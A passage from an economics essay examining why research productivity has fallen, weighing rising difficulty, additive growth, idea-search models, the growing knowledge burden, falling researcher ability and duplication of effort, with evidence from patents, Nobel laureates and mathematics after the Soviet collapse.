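Research productivity fell at nearly the same rate in chips and corn, but β differs because it is that rate divided by the growth rate. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is about 0.2. Corn yields grew by little more than 1% a year, so β is more than 20 times as high. The average β for the four crops is just under 3. In the two rows for listed firms, β is the same even though research productivity fell more than twice as fast by one measure as by the other.

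Bloom and colleagues conclude that chips have the weakest diminishing returns of any of these technologies apart from cotton on the broader count. They attribute the steep fall in research productivity for chips to demand for computing, which grew so quickly that companies kept adding researchers. This moved the industry rapidly through a long series of improvements, each slightly harder than the last.

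With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density reduces the percentage growth from a given effort by about 13%. But the same effort adds about 74% more transistors than it did before the doubling, because absolute gains keep growing whenever β is between 0 and 1.

Fort and colleagues see a weakness in having a different β for every field. The equation treats β as a constant, but economists can always make it fit the data by choosing a new value for each sector or period. For example, US research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, about 4.7-fold by the 1980s and a further 1.7-fold after that. For a single β to explain both falls, TFP would have to have risen about three times as much, in proportional terms, in the first period as in the second. Research productivity even rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, which implies a negative β on this method.

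This does not show that β is zero. Fields may differ in how quickly they get harder, and growth over a single decade is noisy. But if a different β is chosen for each case, the equation only restates the fall in research productivity in different units. To test whether difficulty is the cause, someone would have to estimate β from one period and use it to predict growth in another, or find evidence of difficulty that does not come from growth figures.

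Fort and colleagues suggest three other possible explanations. Researchers' ability to produce ideas may have changed for reasons unrelated to how many ideas already exist, such as government policy. The effect of ideas on growth may have changed. Or researchers may have kept producing ideas that raised productivity while other factors, such as regulation, market structure or climate, reduced growth. Their study measures the effect of research on ideas separately from the effect of ideas on growth.

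### Percentages or absolute gains

Part of the decline comes from measuring progress in percentages, as in the earlier example of the country whose TFP doubled. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, applied this objection to chips. He was discussing a draft that put the rise in researchers at 25-fold, not the later figure of 18-fold. By DeLong's count, chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first, so he found it unsurprising that it should take 25 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

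That figure depends on counting transistors, but people don't value a chip in proportion to how many it has. Suppose each doubling of density makes a chip only 5% more useful. Usefulness then grows by about 2.4% a year, while density grows by 35%. Research productivity still falls by 6.8% a year, since growth is steady in either unit, but β rises from 0.2 to about 2.8, roughly the average for crops. So the low β for chips may be due as much to counting transistors as to how hard chips are to improve.

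Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They call this "just a convenient definition", which is why they offered the more cautious title about exponential growth. They also note that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with the definition.

For the whole US economy, measuring absolute rather than percentage gains makes the decline smaller but does not remove it. Growing at 1.5% a year, total factor productivity roughly tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold. DeLong is right that chip researchers have not become less productive in every sense, but his argument does not extend to the economy as a whole.

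### Does the economy grow by steady steps?

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that total factor productivity (TFP) never grew exponentially. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of almost 2.5% at the start, but after 40 years TFP had about doubled, so the same yearly gain was only about 1.2%. On this view, US productivity has kept rising by the same amount each year since the war, and the percentage growth rate has fallen because the total has grown.

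Philippon tested this by fitting both patterns to data for 1947 to 1983 and forecasting the years up to 2019. The additive forecast came close, while the exponential one was much too high. In data for 23 countries since 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. But the steps became larger in the United States around 1930, and Philippon finds earlier jumps in British income per person in the late 1600s and around 1830. He links such jumps to general-purpose technologies like electricity.

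The two models differ in how much one discovery helps the next. Philippon considers what would have followed if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had happened 20 years earlier. TFP today would be 58% higher under exponential growth, because the early gain would have kept multiplying, but only 10% higher under additive growth. He finds the first figure implausible. A microscope may lead to new molecules and better health, but that chain ends unless the molecules also help someone build a better microscope.

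Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeated the comparison in *Is Growth Additive?*, using a statistical method that updates the probability of each model as new data arrive. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) Even when they gave exponential growth a much higher starting probability, the US data up to 2022 raised the probability of the additive model to nearly 100%. They could not rule out a path that curves upwards more gently than the exponential one. A later version of the paper describes US growth as "conditionally additive".

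Jones and colleagues infer from the shape of TFP alone that φ is close to zero, which means that β is close to 1. Constant research effort would then raise TFP in equal steps. But measured effort has not been constant. If effort grew by 4.3% a year, TFP still rose in equal steps, and no other cause contributed to the decline, β would have to be about 3.9. The same TFP data therefore give very different values of β depending on whether the calculation includes research effort.

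Philippon recognises this problem and suggests ways around it. Extra researchers might create more varieties of product without speeding up growth, or returns to research might diminish very strongly. Jones and colleagues also distrust the effort data. Formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative effort, figures for the years before the Second World War are usually missing, and estimates of φ based on these data are unstable. If total innovative effort grew much more slowly than formal research, a β near 1 would be easier to accept.

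If β is 1 and ideas grow by 1.5% a year, difficulty would account for 1.5 of the 5.1 percentage points of decline. Duplication, lower ability, weaker institutions, weaker pass-through and measurement error would have to account for the other 3.6. Additive growth is good evidence against the assumption that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, but poor evidence about why so many more researchers have not produced larger steps.

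### Observations that could separate the causes

Even an exact value of β would not show that there is a complexity brake, because depletion, the knowledge burden and object complexity all appear in the same term. These causes have different remedies, and depletion is not part of the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described.

Comparing fields can help narrow the choice. If a general worsening of institutions were the only cause, research productivity should fall at a similar rate in fields that share the same universities, funders and regulators, and it should keep falling even when a field has stopped advancing. If difficulty were the only cause, the fall should depend on how far a field has advanced and should stop when the field stops advancing. A shared institutional problem cannot explain why research productivity rose for cotton while it fell for corn. Research productivity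 also fell at similar rates for chips and corn, although the two advanced at very different speeds, which is inconsistent with a single value of β.

The essay *Draft for comment* argues that if research had always been getting harder and nothing else mattered, growth should have been slowing for centuries. Instead, it sped up over the long run. Rising difficulty alone therefore does not fully explain the recent slowdown, and a complete explanation must also include what changed in the twentieth century. One possibility is that the number of researchers stopped growing fast enough to offset rising difficulty, so difficulty could still be part of the explanation.

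To tell the causes apart, researchers need evidence beyond the ratio of growth to effort. For each cause, the table lists an observation that would point to it.

| Possible cause | Term in the equation | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | β | Equally trained researchers find less in old fields, but productivity recovers when they move to a newly opened one |
| Knowledge burden | β | Researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams, most of all in fields with the most to learn |
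| Object complexity | β | Each finding takes more experiments as the number of interacting parts rises, and cheaper experiments help more than longer training |
| Duplication | λ | A sudden rise in the number of researchers lowers output per person at once, with more teams making the same discovery |
| Researcher selection | q | New entrants produce less than established researchers did at the same career stage, while people of constant ability show a smaller decline |
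| Institutional drag | δ | Similar researchers working on similar problems produce more under different funding or regulation, and reforms reverse the decline |
| Weaker pass-through | θ | Direct measures of ideas per researcher hold steady while growth per idea falls |
| Measurement error | e | The decline shrinks when economists measure output directly, allow for delays or count effort differently |
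| Choice of unit | How A is measured | The decline disappears when economists measure absolute gains instead of percentages |

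## Used-up easy finds versus growing knowledge demands

A high value of β, the difficulty parameter, could mean that good discoveries are running out, or that researchers have more to learn before they can make one. Looking for new fields and tools makes sense if discoveries are running out, but shortening training or helping specialists work together makes more sense if there is too much to learn. Economists have modelled both processes, and the models predict different things about who makes discoveries and how.

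### Searching a fixed pool of ideas

The best-known model of depletion is in Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant, and Kortum wanted to know what kind of search would produce that pattern. An earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), gives a full derivation.

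In the model, each researcher has ideas at a constant rate. An idea is a way of making some product at a certain quality, which is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Discovered techniques remain available, so a new idea is useful only if it beats the best existing one.

Suppose researchers have had 100 ideas for improving a product, each equally likely to be the best. The chance that the hundredth beats all the earlier ones is then 1 in 100. For the thousandth idea, it is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of such records after n ideas is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 ideas, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000.

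Every tenfold increase in the number of ideas therefore adds only about 2.3 records. A team that tests 1,000 ideas a year can expect 7.5 records in its first year, 2.3 over the next nine years and 2.3 over the 90 years after that. For records to keep coming at a steady pace, the total number of ideas and the number of researchers both have to grow by a constant percentage every year.

Improvements become rarer because each success raises the standard for the next. This happens whatever the distribution of quality, even if researchers draw ideas at random rather than trying the easiest first.

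Setting records at a steady rate does not guarantee steady growth, since each record could improve on the last by less. Kortum showed that productivity grows by a constant percentage only if quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea exceeds a given quality falls by the same proportion each time that quality doubles. For example, if the chance of exceeding quality A is A^(−3), doubling A makes exceeding it eight times less likely. The best of K ideas then has a quality of about K^(1/3), so it takes about 1,000 ideas to reach quality 10, 8,000 to reach 20, and 64,000 to reach 40.

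Now replace the 3 with β and let S researchers have one idea each per year. The number of ideas grows at the rate S/K, quality grows at 1/β times that rate, and K equals A^β. Therefore:

Ȧ/A = (1/β) S A^(−β)

This is the idea production function with no duplication and constant ability. In Kortum's model, β measures how quickly ideas become scarcer as quality rises.

Companies keep paying for more research because, as the economy grows, a better technique applies to more output and is therefore worth more. If the population and its skills stopped growing, research would eventually end and productivity would stop rising.

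The model matches the trends better than the amounts. When Kortum set it to reproduce the growth of research and productivity, it generally overestimated the share of the country's resources devoted to research. Using other economists' estimates of how much research raises productivity, he could match that share, but then industrial research explained only 10% to 20% of productivity growth. Kortum also assumed that inventors patent a constant share of their inventions, although his earlier work had suggested that this share was falling.

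### New tools and new combinations

One reply is that the pool of ideas does not stay fixed. With a microscope or a new branch of mathematics, researchers can find ideas that nobody could have had before. Kortum acknowledged that successful research might create general knowledge that improves the whole distribution of ideas, but he left this out to keep his model simple. If the distribution improved fast enough, a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth.

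Medical research gives some idea of how fast new easy finds replace used-up ones. As Clancy points out, researchers could stay productive by moving from mature types of treatment to new ones, yet productivity still fell in the disease data from Bloom and colleagues. Either new types of treatment did not arrive fast enough to offset the depletion of old ones, or something else cancelled out their benefits.

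There is also a theoretical argument that the pool of new ideas can never run out. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like plant varieties bred by crossing existing ones. Twenty ideas form 190 pairs and 40 form 780, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs to try. If nothing else limited progress, growth would keep accelerating. Weitzman concluded that the real limit is people's ability to turn a huge number of possible ideas into usable ones.

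This is a good argument that researchers have not run out of things to try, but it does not show that the untried combinations are worth much. Charles Jones (2022) recounts in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that the economist George Akerlof once responded to such calculations by asking whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

Charles Jones combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. In his model, researchers add ingredients to a cookbook and learn the quality of every recipe they can make. Each ingredient can be included or left out, so N ingredients give 2^N recipes. Excellent recipes are much rarer than excellent ideas in Kortum's model, because the odds fall by the same proportion with each fixed increase in quality rather than with each doubling. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but makes the best recipe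 only twice as good.

Productivity therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If each researcher adds the same number every year, a constant workforce raises productivity in equal steps, as in Philippon's additive growth, and β is 1. If the quality of recipes follows a bell curve, β is 2. So even if combinations never run out, exponential growth requires more and more researchers.

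The models differ in how many improvements they predict. In Kortum's model, each improvement is a constant percentage gain on average, so steady growth needs the same number every year. In the cookbook model, improvements get smaller in percentage terms, so steady growth needs ever more of them. Kortum's prediction looked right in the 1990s, because US inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019, however, they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Charles Jones calculates that, in Kortum's model, the increase in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast.

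Changes in patent law may have inflated these counts. But between 1950 and 1990, before the surge that followed those changes, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes. The number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, rose more than 20-fold over the century. Even this series does not fit the cookbook model closely, since it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, partly because of computing. If the counts are a reasonable guide, inventors as a group are making more improvements than before, but each improvement adds a smaller percentage to productivity.

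### The knowledge burden

None of these models includes education. In Kortum's economy, anyone can become a researcher at any moment and is as likely to succeed as a veteran. The economist Benjamin Jones assumed instead that people must learn a great deal before they can add anything new. *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones 2010) summarises this argument and the evidence from his 2009 patent study and related work.

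Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and the number had been growing by about 5.5% a year. If a researcher has time to absorb only a fixed number of articles while the total grows at that rate, the share that one person knows halves about every 13 years.

Researchers can respond by training longer or specializing more narrowly. Longer training leaves fewer years for discovery, and narrower expertise means a project needs more people to cover the same knowledge. Benjamin Jones looked for evidence of both, starting with age.

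| Group and milestone | Period | Rise in average age, in years per century |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, prize-winning work | 1873–1998 | 5.8 |
| Great inventors, major invention | 1900–1991 | 4.9 |
| US patent holders, first patent | 1985–1999 | 6.6 |
| Nobel laureates, highest degree | 1858–1990 | 4.1 |

The trends are similar across very different groups, but some are better established than others. The figure for first patents comes from only 14 years of data, during which the average age at first patent rose by about one year. About half the trend for great achievements arose because the population of scientists and inventors was ageing. After accounting for that, Benjamin Jones found that the most productive age still rose by about eight years over the century. That rise came entirely from people achieving less in their twenties and early thirties.

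Longer training seems to be part of the reason. Three in four laureates who did their prize-winning work before 1900 had a doctorate by age 25, compared with one in five of those who did it since 1980. The world wars provide a test of whether training matters, because they interrupted many young scientists' careers. Those scientists finished their education unusually late and also made their discoveries late, which suggests they had to make up the missed training.

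Teams also grew, with the average number of authors on a paper or inventors on a patent rising by 15% to 20% a decade. Benjamin Jones and his colleagues found that teams had grown in 170 of 171 subfields of science and engineering, all 54 in social science and all 36 in patenting. In 34 of the 36 patenting fields, inventors working alone became less likely to switch to a new area of technology between patents. Teams switched as often as before, so teamwork seems to have compensated for narrower expertise. Fields with more to learn also had larger teams and more specialised inventors.

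By a rough calculation, later starts and larger teams could together explain at most about 2 percentage points of the 5.1% yearly decline in US research productivity. If the age at first patent rose at the same rate throughout the 73 years in which productivity fell 41-fold, inventors started almost five years later at the end than at the beginning. For someone who would otherwise have worked from 30 to 65, that is about a seventh of a career, or 0.2% a year. Team growth of 15% to 20% a decade adds 1.4% to 1.8% a year. The upper limit assumes that larger teams achieved no more than smaller ones once did, and that their members joined no more projects.

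This calculation probably overstates the effect of teams, because it attributes all of their growth to the knowledge burden and excludes any improvement in their work. Team-written science papers published between 1995 and 2005 received 2.6 times as many citations as single-author papers. But the calculation leaves out discoveries that specialists miss because nobody on the team knows enough about the whole problem.

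### What would tell them apart

The knowledge burden should lengthen training and enlarge teams even in a field full of opportunities, whereas the depletion of easy finds should lower results even for people who have mastered their field.

Of the two causes, the Nobel Prize data can show only the growing knowledge burden. Committees award prizes every year, so if scientists of all ages became half as likely to make a great discovery, there would still be about as many laureates, and their ages would not change. The shift towards older laureates is therefore evidence that young researchers have fallen behind older ones, but it doesn't show whether researchers of all ages are making fewer great discoveries.

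Physicists developed quantum mechanics between 1900 and 1927, opening a large new field and making some older knowledge less important. According to Benjamin Jones, physicists during those years earned their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger and younger ages. Both ages were lowest in the late 1920s and then rose, while in other sciences they rose throughout.

New opportunities alone would have helped physicists of every age. Physicists finished their doctorates sooner, which suggests that they also had less to learn. This is only one episode, however, and young physicists may have made more of the discoveries partly because they were less committed to the old theory.

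### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave mathematicians elsewhere new opportunities but also more to learn, whereas quantum mechanics had given physicists new opportunities and less to learn. Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and weaker in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis. Their government had restricted their travel and publishing, and few outsiders read Russian, so much of their work was unfamiliar abroad until about 1990. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such questions.

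Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used this as a natural experiment. They took a ranking of 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s and compared the top three with the bottom three, using 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. They excluded papers with Soviet authors so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not account for the results.

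| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Soviet tradition | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Weak Soviet tradition | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, Agrawal and colleagues estimated that teams grew about 8% more in subfields where the Soviet tradition was strong. The gap in team size between the two groups of subfields had been stable for two decades and began to widen only after 1990.

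Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also began to cite more Soviet work and to specialise. The number of topics an author published on over five years fell by 7% more than in the other group. For early-career authors, the difference was 6%.

One alternative explanation is that Soviet mathematicians who moved to America and Europe increased competition for jobs and journal space, which pushed others to collaborate. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked separately at journals in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians had settled, and found the same pattern.

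The mathematicians formed larger teams and narrowed their focus even though they had a new supply of ideas, which depletion alone would not predict. This is the best evidence that new knowledge itself causes specialisation and teamwork.

The effect was small, however. Teams grew by 23% even where there was little Soviet work to absorb, so most of the growth must have had other causes. The main comparison also covers just six subfields, and the result was not statistically significant when Agrawal and colleagues used the full ranking of 33. The gap took about eight years to become significant and was still widening 12 years later. That is slow for a response to a sudden event, although training new specialists may take a generation.

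The study also did not measure how much mathematicians discovered, only how they organised their work. They may have discovered more per person after 1990 despite the extra learning, because they had so many Soviet results to build on.

### Other reasons for larger teams

Teams may also have grown because email and cheap flights made it easier to work together, because laboratories needed expensive shared equipment, or because academics wanted to spread the risk of failure over more projects. Equipment cannot be the whole explanation. Mathematicians need very little of it, yet the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% in the second half of the twentieth century. Email and cheap flights are harder to rule out. They could also encourage researchers to specialise, since a narrow expert can find partners more easily, but they don't explain why researchers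 finish their education later.

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million papers published since 2000 and found that the number of authors per paper had risen in many fields. When they divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, output per author fell. They suspect that "gift authorship", listing people who contributed little, is a significant cause of this fall. They add that the work of coordinating a larger team could have the same effect.

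Gift authorship makes author counts unreliable, but it does not affect the declines that Bloom and colleagues calculated from research spending, because adding a name to a paper does not increase spending. It is also less of a problem for patents, since US law requires applicants to name the true inventors.

Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that fits poorly with the knowledge-burden explanation. By this estimate, the average number of authors per scientific paper stayed at about two from 1930 to 1970, even though knowledge was accumulating then too. Benjamin Jones's data, by contrast, show teams growing from 1955 onwards.

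Recent evidence on specialisation is also mixed. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled about 48,000 papers from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and the average paper covered a slightly narrower range of topics, as the knowledge burden would predict. But when Nee and colleagues reconstructed the careers of about 1,300 established researchers, they found that the range of topics each person had published on barely changed.

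This counts against the claim that individuals keep getting narrower, but not decisively. Twelve years is a short period, and publication records can make specialists look broader than they are. A statistician who contributes the same analysis to papers on cancer, crops and schools will appear to have wide interests. Nee and colleagues also found that papers tended to receive more citations when the researcher had done more previous work in the same subfield, while a broader record made no clear difference.

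### Objections to the knowledge burden

A more basic objection is that new theories can make old ones unnecessary, so knowledge does not simply pile up. Before Copernicus and Kepler, astronomers had to master a system of circles moving on circles to predict where the planets would appear. Later astronomers could start from ellipses around the sun. UCLA Anderson Review reports that a 2024 study by Esposito similarly argues that ideas lose their value over time. Economic models may therefore exaggerate how much new inventors have to learn.

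This is a good reason not to use the number of published papers as a measure of what a researcher must know. But the knowledge burden requires only that useful knowledge grow faster than people can simplify it, even if some old ideas stop being useful. The ages of physicists fit that description, since they fell during the quantum revolution and then rose again. A study of patents that Charles Jones cites also found that inventors still use more than 80% of all technologies ever developed. This figure does not measure the educational burden directly, because using an old technology is not the same as studying it.

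Tools also reduce the need to learn. A biologist, for example, can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Specialisation and trade let people benefit from knowledge they don't have, so the amount each person must learn depends less on the total stock of knowledge. But a biologist still has to know which questions are open, which methods are reliable and what others have tried. Researchers also train for longer and solo inventors switch fields less, which would be hard to explain if tools had fully offset the growth of knowledge.

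Institutions may also be responsible. Committees that favour applicants with long records would raise the age at which scientists run their own projects, and funders who avoid risk might prefer large teams doing predictable work. This could explain some of the trends in universities, but it is less convincing for inventors. Benjamin Jones found that they are also older when they obtain their first patent, even after he adjusted for whether they worked for a company, a government laboratory or another kind of organisation. Nor does it explain why mathematicians changed their habits most in the subfields where Soviet work was strong, unless institutions treated those subfields differently after 1990.

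The success of beginners is harder to reconcile with the knowledge burden. If mastering a field were essential to changing it, teams with more first-time authors should do worse. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined 29 million papers published between 1941 and 2020 and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors produced more "disruptive" work, meaning that later papers tended to cite it without citing the earlier research it was based on. The pattern held in every decade and in all 19 fields. Beginner-heavy teams also cited more unusual combinations of journals.

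However, the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how papers rank on disruption. A first-time author may also be a doctoral student with many years of education, and teams with many beginners receive fewer citations overall. The knowledge burden mainly concerns how long researchers take to start publishing, but Kamal and Baten measured the kind of work beginners do once they publish. Their results are better evidence that expertise can make researchers conventional than that researchers could do without it.

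### When the subject itself is complex

There is much less evidence for object complexity, the other half of the complexity brake, than for the knowledge burden.

The most relevant trend is in patents. Charles Jones cites research showing that inventors combine more technologies in each patent than they used to. Modern products can be complicated. For example, the most advanced machines for printing computer chips weigh 180 tons and contain parts from 5,000 suppliers. Jones suggests that this may be connected to the growth of teams, because testing a complicated recipe may take more people. Each researcher would then add fewer ingredients a year as the cookbook grew, which would raise β.

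But patents describe things that people chose to build, and inventors may combine more technologies because more are available, not because simpler designs have stopped working. We can also learn little from the trend about natural systems such as the brain, which were as complex a century ago as they are today. Koch's estimates of the number of possible interactions in such systems show how large the task could be, but not how many experiments scientists have needed.

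The medical data from Bloom and colleagues contain a possible sign of growing knowledge demands. Clinical trials' share of published cancer research quadrupled between 1975 and 2006, as one would expect if doctors needed more testing to find each improvement. But they could also have run more trials because regulators demanded stronger evidence, or because better treatments left smaller gains that were harder to detect, which would be a form of depletion.

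Depletion and object complexity are hard to separate because both make experienced researchers run more tests for each finding. They should have different effects when researchers turn to something nobody has studied. If depletion has made a well-explored brain circuit unproductive, an unexplored circuit of the same kind should yield results as quickly as the old one did at first. If the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts, the new circuit should yield results slowly from the start, and a simpler circuit should be easier to study for researchers with the same training and equipment.

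## Changes in who does research and how much they duplicate

Depletion, the knowledge burden and object complexity would each slow a researcher of constant ability. But average ability may have fallen, because research employs a much larger share of the workforce than it once did. Researchers may also repeat more of one another's work as their numbers grow. Either change would lower research productivity even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

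### Why a larger profession may be less able on average

The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen a long way. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), they count people as researchers if they work in science, engineering or a related occupation and report research or development as their main activity. Figures in the July 2026 appendix to the final version (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) imply that the share of American workers who meet this definition rose from about 0.8% in 1960 to 2.2% in 2021. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, later recruits must have lowered the average.

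A profession can grow without its average ability falling. Talented people may have stayed out earlier because of the cost of college, discrimination or better pay elsewhere. Ekerdt and Wu therefore had to estimate how able the newcomers were.

They used a Roy model, in which people choose the work that best suits them, given their abilities and the pay. People first decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other jobs. Each person has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, plus separate abilities for research and for other work. The model holds the range of abilities in the population fixed, so average ability among researchers changes only when different people enter research.

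The research workforce grew mostly because more workers were college graduates. Graduates made up about 10% of workers in 1960 and 39% in 2021, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 8% to under 6%.

### Inferring ability from pay

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. In their model, a person who is twice as able earns twice as much in the same kind of job. When only a small, highly able group goes to college, graduates' pay varies relatively little. As less able people join them, the spread of pay widens, and how much it widens indicates how far the newcomers fall below the earlier graduates. The spread increased considerably after 1960 among both researchers and other graduates.

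Ekerdt and Wu also looked at people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015. After adjusting for gender, race and ethnicity, people who left research had been earning 5.2% less than the researchers who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had been earning 13.4% more than those who stayed in other jobs. If the people who switched were those who found the choice close, the borderline researcher is less able than the average one. However, some may have left research because of bad luck or a cancelled project.

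A rough calculation with the 2024 draft's estimates shows why the fall in ability is so large. About 10.5% of workers had a degree in 1960 and 37% in 2017. Given the spread of general ability in the model, the top 10.5% are about 4.4 times as able as the average person, while the top 37% are about 2.1 times as able. So the average general ability of graduates, and therefore of researchers, roughly halved. The falling share of graduates who chose research offset this slightly, because those least suited to research were the most likely to choose other work.

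The draft's full estimate was a fall of 49% between 1960 and 2017. The paper is now forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, and the estimate in the 2026 appendix is a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, or about 1.2% a year.

This estimate depends mostly on how much pay differences widened, and Ekerdt and Wu assume that selection caused all of the widening. But employers may also have begun paying their best people more, or new technology may have made the highest skills more valuable. If the standard deviation of general ability were half the model's estimate, the same growth in college attendance would lower average ability by about a third.

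Ekerdt and Wu tested some other explanations for the wider spread in pay. Pay spread out by a similar amount among researchers under 35, which suggests that the cause was not older researchers still benefiting from past successes while younger ones struggled. Almost all of the increase was within occupations, so it did not come from researchers moving into occupations with more unequal pay. The model also implies that the pay advantage of college graduates would have been 32% higher if their average ability had not fallen, close to the 30% that other economists had estimated by a different method.

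The profession also opened up to people it had largely excluded. White men made up about 86% of researchers in 1960 and 42% in 2021, according to the appendix. If discrimination had kept out talented women and members of minorities, their arrival should have raised average ability. One version of Ekerdt and Wu's model allows for this by including barriers that differ between groups, while assuming that all groups are equally able on average. Another version assumes that there were no such barriers and that all differences in pay and representation between groups reflect differences in ability. Even in that version, the estimated fall hardly changed when they divided researchers by gender and race. When they divided them by birthplace, for 1970 to 2021, it shrank from 37.6% to 31.7%. They consider the second version's assumption implausible because it would make the average immigrant a better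 researcher than 95% of people born in the United States.

None of these estimates accounts for improvements in the population as a whole. If better schooling or health made everyone more capable, researchers' actual ability fell by less than half.

### How much of the decline selection explains

The number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while TFP growth stayed roughly constant. Progress per researcher therefore fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. If average ability halved, ability-adjusted research effort rose only about threefold. Selection would then explain a twofold fall in research productivity, and other causes would explain the remaining threefold fall.

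Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by graduate pay, which corrects for weaker recruits only if graduates in general are as able as before. Ekerdt and Wu argue that spending should instead be divided by the price of a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can observe without first estimating ability.

The correction makes a large difference to growth forecasts. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu use an example in which TFP grows by 1.5% a year and the population by 1%. Their figures imply that the number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year. With no duplication, the difficulty parameter β is the growth of research effort divided by the growth of TFP, which is 1.72 if effort grows as fast as the number of researchers. Subtracting the 1.2% yearly fall in ability reduces effort growth to about 1.4% and β to 0.93. If β were 1, constant research effort would raise TFP by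 the same absolute amount each year.

The share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, research effort grows only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, and long-run growth is 1% divided by β. The forecast is 0.58% a year without the correction and 1.08% with it, or 1.85 times as high. Both are below 1.5% because the rising share of researchers has been adding to growth, and that extra growth will end when the share levels off.

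Ekerdt and Wu call the loss of ability transitional because it depends on the share of people who do research. If the population doubles and 2% of workers are still researchers, the profession draws from the same part of the ability range as before, so its average stays the same. Average ability will therefore stop falling once the share stops rising, though it won't necessarily recover. The decline could continue for decades, since the share was still rising in 2021.

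A recruit who is half as able as the average researcher lowers progress per researcher but still adds to total research, so lower average ability is not a reason to employ fewer researchers.

### Test scores, doctoral students and inventors

Test scores are evidence of ability that does not depend on pay. Ekerdt and Wu compared two groups of Americans who took a US military aptitude test when they were young, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later group, but other workers' scores showed no such change. A growing knowledge burden could not have caused this directly, because people took the test before starting research careers. However, the comparison covers only two generations and includes many engineers who do no research.

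Evidence from Denmark comes closer to an experiment. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when a 2002 policy expanded enrolment. But this result concerns which university graduates go into research, whereas Ekerdt and Wu attribute nearly all of the American decline to changes in who goes to university.

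They also looked at inventors, grouped by the decade of their first US patent. They counted only patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career, and only citations received within ten years of each patent's grant. Inventors who started in the 1990s received about 13% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap was 30% for the 2000s group and 43% for the 2010s group. Adjusting for the type of technology and the number of co-inventors barely changed these figures. Later groups also produced fewer breakthrough patents per inventor, although the number per research dollar has risen.

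This looks like falling ability, but Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that a growing knowledge burden could produce the same pattern. Comparing inventors at the same career stage does not rule this out, because those with more to learn than their predecessors will achieve less in their first ten years even if they are just as able. The patent data are therefore weak evidence for falling ability in particular. A better test would compare inventors who had the same early test scores but started in different decades. If the later inventors still did worse, lower ability could not be the reason.

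Publication records have a similar weakness. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistent Inequality in Publishing in Economics* (2026), the number of economists has grown almost sixfold since 1990, and newcomers publish in lower-ranked journals. The top 1% of authors received 38.4% of the credit for papers in the five leading journals in 1990 and 78.3% in 2025. The newcomers may be less able, but limited space in the leading journals would force many good economists to publish elsewhere anyway. Part of the increase in the top 1%'s share is also arithmetic, because 1% of a profession almost six times as large is almost six times as many people.

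### How researchers duplicate each other's work

Even if all researchers were equally able, output per researcher could fall as the profession grew, because more of them would be working on the same problems. Two people who separately solve the same problem produce little more than one would have. For example, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

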